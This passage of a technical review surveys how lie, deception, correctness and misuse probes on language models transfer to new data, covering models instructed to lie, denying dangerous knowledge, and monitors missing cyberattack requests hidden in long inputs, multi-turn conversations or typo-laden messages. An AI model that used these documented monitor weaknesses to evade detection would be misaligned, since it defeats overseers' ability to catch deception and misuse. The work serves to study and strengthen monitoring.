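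The failure on sycophantic lies also has more than one explanation. The model switched to the expert's answer in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when it had been confident. Sometimes the expert may have persuaded it, in which case there was no lie for a truth probe to find. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, but an expert can also talk a model out of a correct answer. *Did you lie?* (2026), an evaluation of lie detectors, discusses a similar doubt about models trained specifically to lie, which may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to contradict.

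On expectation-inverted lies, a perfect detector of factual truth would have an AUROC of 0, because the true statements are labelled as lies. This helps explain the 0.28. Reversing that probe's scores would give an AUROC of 0.72, so the probe had partly learned factual truth, which is the opposite of this dataset's labels. The inverted labels also mean that the direction found by training on all domains cannot be a direction for factual truth, because it has to rank true statements as honest in one dataset and as dishonest in another.

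How a model was trained also affects transfer. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. In two Qwen models, the probes' directions changed similarly only when the probes had a stronger penalty on large weights.

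### Why failed transfer does not rule out a general direction

Earlier studies treated failed transfer and low similarity between probes as evidence that models have no general truth direction. Ying and colleagues reject this inference because training on one domain may fail to find a general direction even if one exists.

For example, in the XOR argument, a probe trained only on statements without "not" can rely equally on truth and on the XOR of truth and "not". These signals cancel in statements that contain "not", so the probe does no better than chance on them, although a probe that relied on truth alone would have worked. Training on both kinds of statement finds the direction that works for both, because the XOR no longer predicts the label.

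But success after joint training does not prove that the domains share a feature. Suppose five domains each have a separate feature for truth, along which true and false statements lie six units apart, with normal noise of standard deviation 1. In the other four domains that feature contains only noise. Each domain's own probe is then almost perfect at home and has an AUROC of 0.5 elsewhere. A probe that adds up all five features has an AUROC of

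$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{6}{\sqrt{2 \cdot 5}}\right) \approx 0.97$$

in every one of the five domains, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. On a sixth domain with its own feature, the summed probe would still be guessing.

The recovery after joint training therefore shows that one direction works for all the domains in the training data. Testing whether it would work on another domain requires leaving that domain out of training. Azizian's team did this with its seven tasks, and performance on the omitted task fell substantially. A probe trained on all seven tasks performed about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes, as it would in the example.

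Ying and colleagues similarly suggest that general directions may be combinations of domain-specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the model's output. In a smaller Llama model, they added each direction to the activations and measured how the gap between the log-probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer changed. Domain-specific directions widened the gap by 0.05 on average, while the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the test used factual questions, which favours directions from factual datasets.

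Better evidence for the proposed spectrum comes from repeatedly deleting a probe's direction and training a new probe. When Ying and colleagues did this with probes trained on all domains, each of the first five directions was accurate in every domain, though the directions were orthogonal to one another. After further rounds removed the directions shared by several domains, new probes still separated true from false in their own domain but were close to chance in the others. The same activations can therefore contain both directions that work in every domain and directions that work in only one.

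When a probe works on a second dataset, this shows transfer only if the probe was not retrained, because retraining tests only whether the information can be decoded there. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compares retrained and unchanged probes in a Gemma model with about nine billion parameters, which either received a piece of information directly or had to infer it, and sometimes answered deceptively. Probes retrained on the inference task reached an AUROC of 1.000 by layer 24. A probe fitted when the information was given directly, and then left unchanged, never exceeded 0.864 on the inference task in a model instructed to deceive. In a version trained with rewards, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282.

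### A similarity measure that accounts for transfer

Azizian's team found a correlation of only 0.59 between the cosine similarity of two probes and how well each worked on the other's task. Ying and colleagues argue that the fault lies with ordinary cosine similarity, which counts every dimension equally, although their activations had 8,192 dimensions and varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions. Their alternative, Mahalanobis cosine similarity, weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it:

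$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $w_A$ is the probe from the source dataset, $w_B$ is the probe from the target dataset and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations in the target's test data. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. The measure is therefore the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same stimuli.

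Across pairs of datasets, a linear fit on this weighted measure explained 98% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. In simulations with five kinds of data, the weighted measure always explained at least 95% of the variance, while ordinary cosine similarity sometimes explained as little as 1%.

The close fit is less mysterious than it looks. If the target probe is nearly perfect and its scores vary little within each class, its scores are almost the same thing as the labels. The similarity is then roughly the correlation $r$ between the source probe's scores and the correct labels. With two classes of equal size and normally distributed scores of equal spread,

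$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}}\right).$$

This gives 0.50 for $r = 0$, 0.67 for $r = 0.3$, 0.79 for $r = 0.5$ and 0.92 for $r = 0.7$, increasing almost linearly with $r$.

The measure requires $w_B$, a probe trained on labeled target data, so it cannot predict transfer to unlabeled queries. A researcher with those target labels could measure the source probe's AUROC directly. The measure is more useful for interpreting low cosine similarities in published results.

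### Changes of style

A deception probe can also fail when the kind of deception stays the same but the writing style changes. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested this on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The training data paired answers given under an honest system prompt (instructions that precede the conversation) with answers given under a deceptive one. On new examples in the same plain style, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998.

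Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as that of a pirate, a child or a robot. The average AUROC fell to 0.65, 0.76, 0.61 and 0.49, in order from the smallest model to the largest. The largest model follows style instructions most closely, which may be why its activations moved furthest from those in the training data.

To see whether more varied training would help, Kumar added four of the styles to the probes' training data for two models and tested the new probes on the other four styles. The table gives the average AUROC on the four unseen styles.

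| Probe | 4-billion model | 27-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training data, first experiment | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Plain training data, second experiment | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Training data with four added styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

Kumar concludes that the fragility came from narrow training data, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. In the 27-billion-parameter model, most of the improvement came from using layer 34 instead of layer 27 in the second experiment, and it was already present with plain training data. Varied training data then raised the AUROC from 0.921 to 0.983, a useful gain that was largest for sarcastic answers (0.79 to 0.93). However, a researcher without labelled examples in new styles would have had little reason to prefer layer 34.

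It is also unclear whether these probes detect deception. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model gave the correct answer even though the prompt told it to lie. The probes identified these examples as reliably as the real lies. They may be detecting an intention to deceive, or merely the instruction to lie.

Kumar's tests across kinds of deception fit the second explanation better. The probes trained on honest and deceptive prompts had AUROCs of only 0.44 to 0.57 on deceptive role-play. In the largest model, their AUROC fell to 0.15 on MASK, a benchmark in which models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Retraining probes on the source data at the layer that suited the target dataset did not improve transfer on average.

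Kumar takes these results as evidence against a single deception direction, and also cites a probe restricted to the highest-variance direction, which reached only 0.61 to 0.80. The restricted probe's result does not support that conclusion, because an ordinary linear probe also uses just one direction and reached at least 0.998 on the same data. The result shows only that the direction the ordinary probe uses is not the one along which activations vary most.

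### The system prompt used in training

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured how much the choice of system prompt matters. Their probes learn from pairs in which the model appears to make the same factual statement, once after an honest prompt and once after a dishonest one. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompts, the factual statements, the layer and the part of the response from which they took activations. They tested how well the probes detected deception in three other datasets.

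The system prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in performance. The layer explained 2.7%, the factual statements 2.5%, and the part of the response 0.6%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the system prompt explained 71.0%.

The design explains some of this gap. Both classes contain the same statements, so only the prompt distinguishes an honest example from a dishonest one, and changing the prompts changes the concept that the probe learns. The percentages also depend on how varied the prompts, datasets and layers were. The prompts described many kinds of behaviour, while the datasets all contained short facts and the three layers all came from the middle and later part of the network. The choice of layer could have explained more if the layers had covered a wider range, as seems to have happened in Kumar's experiments.

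Natarajan and colleagues asked whether different kinds of deception need different prompts. They wrote prompts for 16 kinds, including bluffing, concealment and exaggeration, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. A standard pair of prompts gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on separate examples, reached 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 specialised probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

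The last figure is too optimistic for practical use, because each probe was chosen by its score on the same data it was tested on. When the best probe on half of a dataset was tested on the other half, it came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. A more demanding test used new artificial datasets, one for each kind of deception. The probe designed for a given kind beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases, but was among the three best in only eight. Knowing the kind of deception in advance therefore helps, though not reliably.

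One example suggests that the standard probe may have learned to react to answers that go against the model's instructions. A prompt cast the model as a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software faults in the 737 MAX. The standard probe marked a truthful admission as deceptive, while a probe trained with prompts about outright lies correctly marked it as honest.

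### Falsehoods told in a role

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested that possibility directly. They had three language models play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *1984*. The resulting dataset contains 8,916 answers, half from these characters and half from the ordinary assistant.

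They used it to test eight probes from earlier work and an adapted version of one of them. In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second, they placed both the true and the false answer after the character's prompt, so the prompt no longer distinguished them.

A separate test put truth in conflict with obedience to instructions. The model had to put its answer to a sum, such as 7 + 6, in square brackets, but the correct answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. A probe that tracks obedience instead of truth ranks the wrong answer above the correct one. The table gives the AUROC of several probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

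| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
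| Paired true and false replies to one prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Facts plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Most of the earlier probes did reasonably well with the original prompts, but two of them scored below 0.5 when the prompt no longer revealed the label. The score of the probe trained on pairs of replies to the same prompt hardly changed, probably because the prompt didn't reveal the label in its training data either. However, this probe did worse than any other in the table when truth and obedience conflicted.

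The last row shows a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. They started with simple true and false statements, some of them negated, and added yes-or-no questions that instruct the model to give the wrong answer. For these questions, the obedient answer is always false, and the models gave it a probability above 99%. A probe therefore cannot succeed by detecting whether an answer is obedient or likely.

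The new probe was trained on a task close to the one in the last column, so its perfect score there is less informative than its score on the characters. Its training data contained no such characters, yet its AUROC was at least 0.90 in all three models. Other confounds seem to remain, however. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar tests, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

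These scores also depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues call a statement a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant would say, even when it fits the character the model is playing. They chose this definition because a false answer can mislead a user whatever the model's role. Someone who wants to detect an intention to deceive might not count a flat-earther character's sincere-sounding claims as lies, so for their purpose a probe that doesn't flag those claims could be working correctly.

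### Different kinds of lie

Deceptive answers also differ in how they mislead. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared training data containing fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They trained probes at two depths of the language model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and tested them on four datasets with other kinds of lie, such as a model hiding a user's gender or denying that it has dangerous knowledge.

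No kind of training lie was best overall. At the shallower depth, exaggerations worked best for one dataset, fabrications for another and omissions for a third. For the fourth, the original training data without any of the three worked best. The order changed at the greater depth. A mixture of all three was never the best at either depth. Moustafa and colleagues did not test the differences for statistical significance, so the rankings may not be stable.

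The probes failed most clearly on a dataset in which models denied having dangerous knowledge. Most had an AUROC between 0.12 and 0.16, which means they usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Random labelling errors cannot explain this result, because they would pull the AUROC towards 0.5, not below it. A probe trained on part of the same dataset, using activations from a follow-up question about deception, reached about 0.95, so those activations could separate the lies from the honest answers. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the lies resemble the refusals that models learn in safety training. If so, a probe trained on ordinary lies may treat a refusal as a sign of honesty. Reversing the scores would give a useful detector for this dataset, but knowing to reverse them requires labels from it.

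The poor results for mixed training seem to conflict with those of Ying and Kumar, who both found that variety helped. The kind of variety may explain the difference. Ying's joint training set included examples from every test domain, and Kumar's contained several styles of the same prompted deception that appeared in the test. Moustafa's mixture added more kinds of lie, but none in which a model concealed dangerous knowledge. Adding a single format that separated truth from obedience improved Von Klinski's probe. In these experiments, adding more kinds of example did not help by itself, but variety did help when another feature tracked the label in the original training data and no longer did so in the added data or the queries.

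## How correctness and misuse probes transfer, and what affects it

Correctness probes predict whether a language model's answer is correct. They tend to have clearer labels than deception probes, because researchers disagree about what counts as a lie but can usually check an answer against a reference answer or, for a program, by running it. Developers also use probes to detect misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Both kinds of probe usually lose accuracy on new data, and the size of the loss depends on the data and the probe's design.

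### Correctness probes at five distances from their training data

Earlier papers reported both strong and weak transfer for correctness probes. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, surveyed this work and found that no two papers had tested on the same combination of new datasets. They built a common test, ProbeDrift, and used it to train over 2,000 probes.

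Three of their test datasets ask questions with answers of about two words. The other three, a set of medical questions and two collections of news articles to summarise, have reference answers of about 37 words. For each test dataset, Stacey and colleagues trained probes on 1,800 examples from five different sources:

- the same dataset;
- nine other datasets, covering both question answering and summarisation;
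- one other dataset for the same task;
- several datasets for the other task;
- one dataset for the other task.

Their labels were mostly continuous ratings from AlignScore, a model that measures how well an answer agrees with a reference. AUROC needs labels with two values, so they used the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) instead. Suppose a user discards answers one at a time, starting with those the probe considers least reliable, and calculates the average correctness of the remaining answers after each step. If $A$ is the area under the resulting curve, then

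$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{random}}},$$

where $A_{\text{random}}$ is the area when the user discards answers at random and $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the area when the user discards the worst answers first. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.

For example, if three of four answers are correct, an ideal ranking discards the wrong answer first, so the averages are 75%, 100%, 100% and 100%, with a mean of 93.75%. Random discarding gives a mean of 75%. If the probe ranks one correct answer below the wrong one, the averages are 75%, 67%, 100% and 100%, with a mean of 85.4%. The PRR is then $10.4/18.75 \approx 0.56$.

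The table gives the PRR for Llama-3.1-8B. The probe is a small neural network with three hidden layers, trained on activations from the model's middle layer. Sequence probability is the probability the model assigned to its whole answer, and computing it requires no probe.

| Source of the training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.03 |
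| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, other task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, other task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| None (sequence probability) | 0.57 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the probe did better than sequence probability when tested on the original dataset, but sequence probability did better whenever the training data came from elsewhere. Stacey and colleagues compared 11 trained methods on two language models. On short answers from a new source, only one method ever beat sequence probability, by 0.59 to 0.57, and that method uses sequence probability as one of its inputs.

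The scores do not fall steadily down the table. One dataset for the same task was a worse source of training data than several for the other task, perhaps because it contained only medical questions. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their settings differ in several ways at once, including the variety, subject, difficulty and length of the examples. The scores also come from single training runs. When they repeated some experiments five times, the average PRR after training on the other task was 0.22, compared with 0.30 in the original run. Small differences between the lower rows therefore mean little, but the drop from the first row is much larger than this variation.

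### Why the probes fail although the information remains

When Stacey and colleagues trained and tested linear probes on each dataset separately, the probes still worked. The activations for the new datasets therefore contain information about correctness, but probes trained on other datasets cannot detect it.

They examined this further by finding the two directions in Llama's activations that best followed the correctness ratings in the training data. On SciQ, a set of science questions, predictions from directions found on SciQ itself had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the ratings, compared with 0.46 for directions from the nine other datasets and 0.25 for directions from summarisation. On the medical questions in PubMedQA, the corresponding correlations were 0.35, −0.07 and −0.09. The directions that failed on PubMedQA had fitted their own training data well, with correlations of 0.62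 and 0.55.

Refitting the probe helps rule out the possibility that the new data carry less information, which partly explained the drop in Garg's small networks. Stacey and colleagues conclude instead that the relation between activations and correctness appears to change between datasets, which would be a conditional shift, as in the earlier example of a confound. However, refitting would also restore performance if the relation stayed the same but was curved, or if the new activations varied along directions that were constant in the training data. In all three cases, the direction a probe learns from one dataset is a poor guide to another, although the concept can be decoded from both.

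If the training data were only too narrow, a single probe trained on all the datasets could match the separate probes. If the same activation corresponds to a different chance of a correct answer in each dataset, no single probe can match them all, however much data it is trained on. Simply adding examples helped little in these experiments. The PRR on the other task fell from 0.30 to 0.17 with twice as much training data, and rose only to 0.32 with four times as much.

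### Design choices that barely show on the original data

Some choices in building a probe hardly affect its score on the original data but greatly affect its score on other data. The next table gives averages over six language models and three datasets.

| Activations given to the probe | Same dataset | Nine other datasets | Other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, averaged over the answer | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
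| Final layer, averaged over the answer | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Middle layer, last token of the answer | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The model computes an activation for each token, which is a word or part of a word. On the original data, the three options differ by at most 0.04, so a researcher would have little reason to avoid the final layer or the last token. On the other task, either choice cuts the score by more than half. Many earlier studies used the final layer. Probes on a small Qwen model transferred better from a later layer than from the middle one, so the middle layer is not always best.

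The probe's architecture mattered less among nonlinear probes, but the training method made a large difference for linear ones. A linear probe trained by gradient descent scored 0.26 on the other task, about the same as the neural network, while one fitted by solving the least-squares equations directly scored 0.05. This is probably because, with fewer examples than weights, the direct solution can fit every training rating exactly, including errors, by using large weights along directions with little variance. Gradient descent changes those weights slowly, so stopping it early acts like a penalty on them. Consistent with this, the direct solution improved to 0.16 when the researchers first reduced the activations to their main directions of variation.

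The choice of correctness rating had the largest effect on long answers. Stacey and colleagues trained some probes on ratings from GPT-5 instead of AlignScore, and tested each probe against both sets of ratings. The table shows the PRR on PubMedQA for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training ratings | Test ratings | Same dataset | Nine other datasets | Other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
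| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

With GPT-5's ratings in both training and testing, the probe kept 45% to 67% of its original score on new data, so the near-total failure on long answers is partly due to using AlignScore. In the third row, the probe fails even on new examples from its own dataset, because the two ratings measure different things. For example, AlignScore gives low ratings to answers that consist only of "yes" or "no", so a probe could raise its score by recognising that format, though this was not enough for a good score.

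It isn't clear whether GPT-5 or AlignScore rates long answers better. One of the researchers compared 50 pairs of news summaries, and their preferences matched GPT-5's ratings somewhat more than AlignScore's, but the margins of error overlapped widely.

Stacey and colleagues also combined the probe with sequence probability, giving the probe less weight the further a query was from the training data. If $R$ is the share of training examples closer to the centre of the training data than the query is, sequence probability gets a weight of $R + 0.5$, up to a maximum of 1, and the probe gets the rest. The method therefore ignores the probe once $R$ reaches 0.5. On short answers from Llama, the combination had a PRR of 0.66 on the original data, better than either part alone, and 0.61 with the nine other datasets. In the three remaining settings it scored 0.57, the same as sequence probability.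 Like the posterior variance of a Bayesian probe, the distance was used to decide when to ignore the probe. The method did not help with long answers, because sequence probability is no better than guessing on them.

### Sparse features under covariate shift

Training probes on sparse autoencoder features might also improve transfer. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept. A probe that used only relevant features might ignore accidental regularities in its training data.

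Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on eight datasets with a covariate shift, where the inputs changed but the label's meaning stayed the same. They translated some test sets into another language, altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in others, and used existing collections of unusually difficult sentences for the rest. Logistic regression on the activations of Gemma-2-9B often transferred better than a probe on sparse autoencoder features.

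In one task, a single sparse feature detected whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. In an English dataset, a feature for the English words and a feature for the idea of a living room have the same value, so nothing in the training data favors the second. Ordinary logistic regression can spread its weight over many directions, which may be why it kept more of the general signal.

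The researchers also asked a language model to identify irrelevant features from their descriptions, then removed those features. Removing them raised the AUROC on new data by 0.02 for one task and 0.05 for another, much less than the shift had lowered it. Most of the loss therefore came from features that seemed relevant but didn't respond to the new inputs.

### Code in a new language or from a new benchmark

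*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) separates two kinds of correctness. Language models wrote programs and then judged, with "yes" or "no", whether each program was correct. One set of probes predicted whether the program passed its tests, and another predicted whether the model's judgement was right.

For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the AUROC of the first kind of probe fell from 0.88 to 0.79 when the programming language changed between Python, C++ and Java. A probe trained on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, reached 0.84 on that dataset and 0.66 on BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks. Most of this drop came from the harder data, since a probe trained on BigCodeBench itself reached only 0.69 there.

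Probes for the model's judgement transferred worse, with AUROC falling from 0.76 to 0.67 when the language changed. A probe trained on LiveCodeBench scored 0.70 there but 0.48 on BigCodeBench, slightly worse than guessing. A conditional shift could explain this failure. Campos and colleagues' percentages imply that Qwen3-Coder correctly classified about 69% of failing programs on LiveCodeBench but only 35% on BigCodeBench. A sign that a program is faulty therefore predicts a correct judgement on LiveCodeBench and a wrong one on BigCodeBench.

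Even the methods that transferred successfully were worse at ranking different programs for the same problem. Campos and colleagues found that after a change of language, the AUROC within a problem was only 0.58 to 0.64, compared with 0.67 to 0.81 across all programs. The methods mostly detected which problems the model tends to fail. This helps in deciding which problems need more testing, but not in choosing the best of ten solutions to one problem.

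They also tried restricting the probe to directions the model uses. To find these, they copied part of the activation from one program's judgement into another's and searched for six directions that carried over the "yes" or "no" answer. For Qwen3-Coder, the score of a probe limited to these directions fell only from 0.76 to 0.73 when the language changed, and the probe did better than probes on random sets of six directions. It had no such advantage for gpt-oss-20b, the other model they tested. The restricted probe also did no better than chance on BigCodeBench after training on LiveCodeBench. Evidence that a direction controls a model's answer is therefore not enough to show that a probe using it will transfer.

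Correctness probes can transfer well when the change in the data is small and well defined. *Legible Failures* (2026) studied errors in which a language model confuses the items described in its prompt. It varied the vocabulary, the irrelevant text or the amount of interfering material, one at a time. In all six models, an unchanged probe still detected errors better than the model's own confidence did after each change. With two changes combined, the probe did better in five of the six.

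### Misuse probes with one dataset left out

Misuse probes are usually trained on many collections of harmful and harmless prompts, and the collection a prompt comes from can become a confound. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets. The prompts included ordinary emails, programming exercises, scams and hidden instructions meant to take over a model.

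With a random split, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998. When each dataset was held out in turn for testing and the probes were trained on the other 28, the linear probe's average AUROC was 0.814, and the best average among five probe architectures was 0.918.

These averages cover only seven datasets, because the other 22 contain a single class and AUROC requires both. The single-class datasets may also explain the strong results on the random split, since a probe can label their prompts correctly by recognising which dataset they came from. David and colleagues conclude that their probes learned a mixture of malicious intent and surface features of the datasets.

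A monitor that checks many harmless messages needs a very low rate of false alarms, and at such a rate, a drop in AUROC from 0.998 to 0.918 can mean missing most malicious prompts. If the scores in both classes were normally distributed with equal spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.998 would detect 96% of malicious prompts at 1% false alarms, and one with 0.918 would detect 36%. The measured drop was similar. At 1% false alarms, the linear probe detected 97.4% of malicious prompts with a random split and 38.9% on the datasets left out. The architecture with the best AUROC detected 46.3%.

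These detection rates also depend on setting a new threshold for each dataset, which requires labels. When David and colleagues pooled the predictions for all seven datasets, the best architecture's AUROC dropped from 0.918 to 0.810, because a score that was high in one dataset could be low in another.

On average, the dataset affected performance more than the architecture did. The linear probe's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.16 across datasets, while the averages for the best and worst architectures differed by 0.10. All five architectures wrongly labelled at least 97% of one collection of harmless conversations as malicious. But on some datasets the architecture made a large difference. The linear probe correctly classified 7% of a set of harmless requests to use software tools, while another architecture correctly classified 99.9%. On a set of malicious instructions hidden in tool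 output, the linear probe caught every example and that other architecture caught 7%. Without labels from the new source, a researcher could not have known which architecture to choose.

### Typing errors

Much smaller changes can also affect a probe. David and colleagues added an average of 3.3 common typing errors to each message, such as a wrong letter in the last word or a full stop in place of a question mark. The linear probe's detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Its AUROC barely reflected this drop, falling from 0.998 to 0.993.

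The probe was vulnerable because it used only the activation at the end of the user's message. In three language models, a single wrong letter rotated the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average. About ten tokens later, the change had shrunk to less than 15% of its original size. An error in the middle of a message therefore had little effect on this probe. The test was severe because it placed several errors near the end. David and colleagues do not claim that their combination of errors matches what real users type.

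Probes that combined activations from the whole message lost at most half a percentage point. This may help explain why averaging over the answer improved transfer in Stacey's experiments. But when every second word contained an error, one probe that averaged over the whole message lost 17 points, while the probe at the end of the message lost 7.

Training the linear probe on messages with errors raised its detection rate on the altered messages from 85.4% to 93.8%. It was more effective to add a fixed text of about 30 tokens after each message and train the probe on the activation at the end of that text, which raised the rate to 98.7%. The fixed text also raised detection on unfamiliar datasets from 38.9% to 47.2%, still less than half the rate on the original random split.

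### Long inputs and conversations

Averaging has the opposite effect when the relevant part of the input is short. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short inputs and tested them on inputs of up to about a million tokens, in which a request came before, after or between large amounts of code.

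Suppose a probe gives each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request a score of +10 and every other token a score of −1, and flags an input if its average score is positive. If the input containing the request is 500 tokens long, the average is +0.1 and the probe flags it. If the input is 900,000 tokens long, the average is almost exactly −1 and the probe does not flag it.

Using the highest token score avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely on long inputs. If each harmless token independently has a one in ten million chance of scoring high by accident, a harmless input of 500 tokens triggers the probe 0.005% of the time, while one of 900,000 tokens triggers it about 9% of the time. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues used a probe that calculates a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

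The table shows the share of attacks that each method missed and the share of harmless inputs that it flagged. The last row gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when prompted to classify the inputs.

| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, linear probe | 14% | 99% | 0.5% | 63% | 8% |
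| Weighted average | 10% | 88% | 0% | 36% | 3% |
| Highest scores | 15% | 0.4% | 8% | 31% | 3% |
| Highest window | 9% | 3% | 1.2% | 26% | 11% |
| Weighted average, trained on long inputs | 9% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 6% | 0.7% | 14% | 20% |

The window probe performed almost as well on long inputs as on short ones, although its training data contained no long inputs. Adding long inputs to the weighted-average probe's training data worked about as well, but training then took 22 times as much compute. Architecture mattered much more than in Stacey and David's experiments, probably because the researchers here knew in advance how the inputs would change and could design for it.

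Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold on short inputs, and a lower threshold for long inputs might have caught more of the long attacks. The plain average may therefore still contain information about long attacks, despite missing 99% of them. The error rates combine the effect of a badly placed threshold with any loss in the probe's ability to rank attacks above harmless inputs.

Conversations with several turns remained difficult, even though the training data included some. In the test, attackers began with harmless or ambiguous questions and became openly malicious only later. The window probe missed 26% of these conversations, three times its miss rate on short attacks. A probe that tracked a moving average of the scores missed only 5%, but it also flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. The false-alarm rates for conversations are imprecise because the test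 probably included only 61 harmless conversations, since every rate is a multiple of 1/61. The gap between 3% and 11% would then amount to five conversations.

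## Procedures for probing when the query distribution is unknown

Researchers often know less about the queries than Kramár's team knew about its long inputs. They may have only unlabeled queries, a rough idea of what kinds of queries to expect, or no information at all.

### When unlabelled queries are available

A sensible first step is to check whether the queries differ from the observations. Vargas, Tsou and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift*, compared two parts of Sentiment140, a collection of tweets. Emoticons supplied the labels for the 1.6 million tweets in the larger part, while people labelled the 359 tweets about selected subjects in the smaller part. They plotted both parts along the two directions in which the final-layer activations varied most, and the parts visibly separated in five of six language models.

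A visible gap in the plot shows that the distributions differ, but the lack of a gap is little evidence that they match, because the parts may differ along other directions or the same activations may go with different labels. Vargas and colleagues acknowledge that the plot is not a statistical test.

Labelling a few hundred queries, if possible, is probably the best use of effort. A linear probe trained on 300 of the hand-labelled tweets was 86% accurate on the other 59. The language model GPT-2, retrained in full on 20,000 emoticon tweets, was 84% accurate on the hand-labelled ones. The two results differ in method as well as data, but they suggest that a small sample of queries can be as useful as a large sample from another source.

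Without labels, a researcher can give more weight to observations that resemble the queries. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proposed this method, now called importance weighting. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_{\text{query}}(a_i)}{p_{\text{obs}}(a_i)}\,\ell(w; a_i, y_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the probe's loss on observation $i$. Averaging over the observations multiplies each term by $p_{\text{obs}}$, which cancels the denominator. Under covariate shift, the result is the average loss on the queries.

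Suppose again that $y = x^2$, with observations spread uniformly over $[0, 2]$ and queries over $[1, 2]$. The densities are 1/2 and 1, so observations above 1 get a weight of 2 and those below 1 get a weight of 0. The unweighted line is $2x - 2/3$. The weighted line, $3x - 13/6$, is the best line for the queries and lowers the average squared error on them from 0.089 to 0.006. However, it suits only these queries, since it raises the error on $[0, 1]$ from 0.089 to 1.34.

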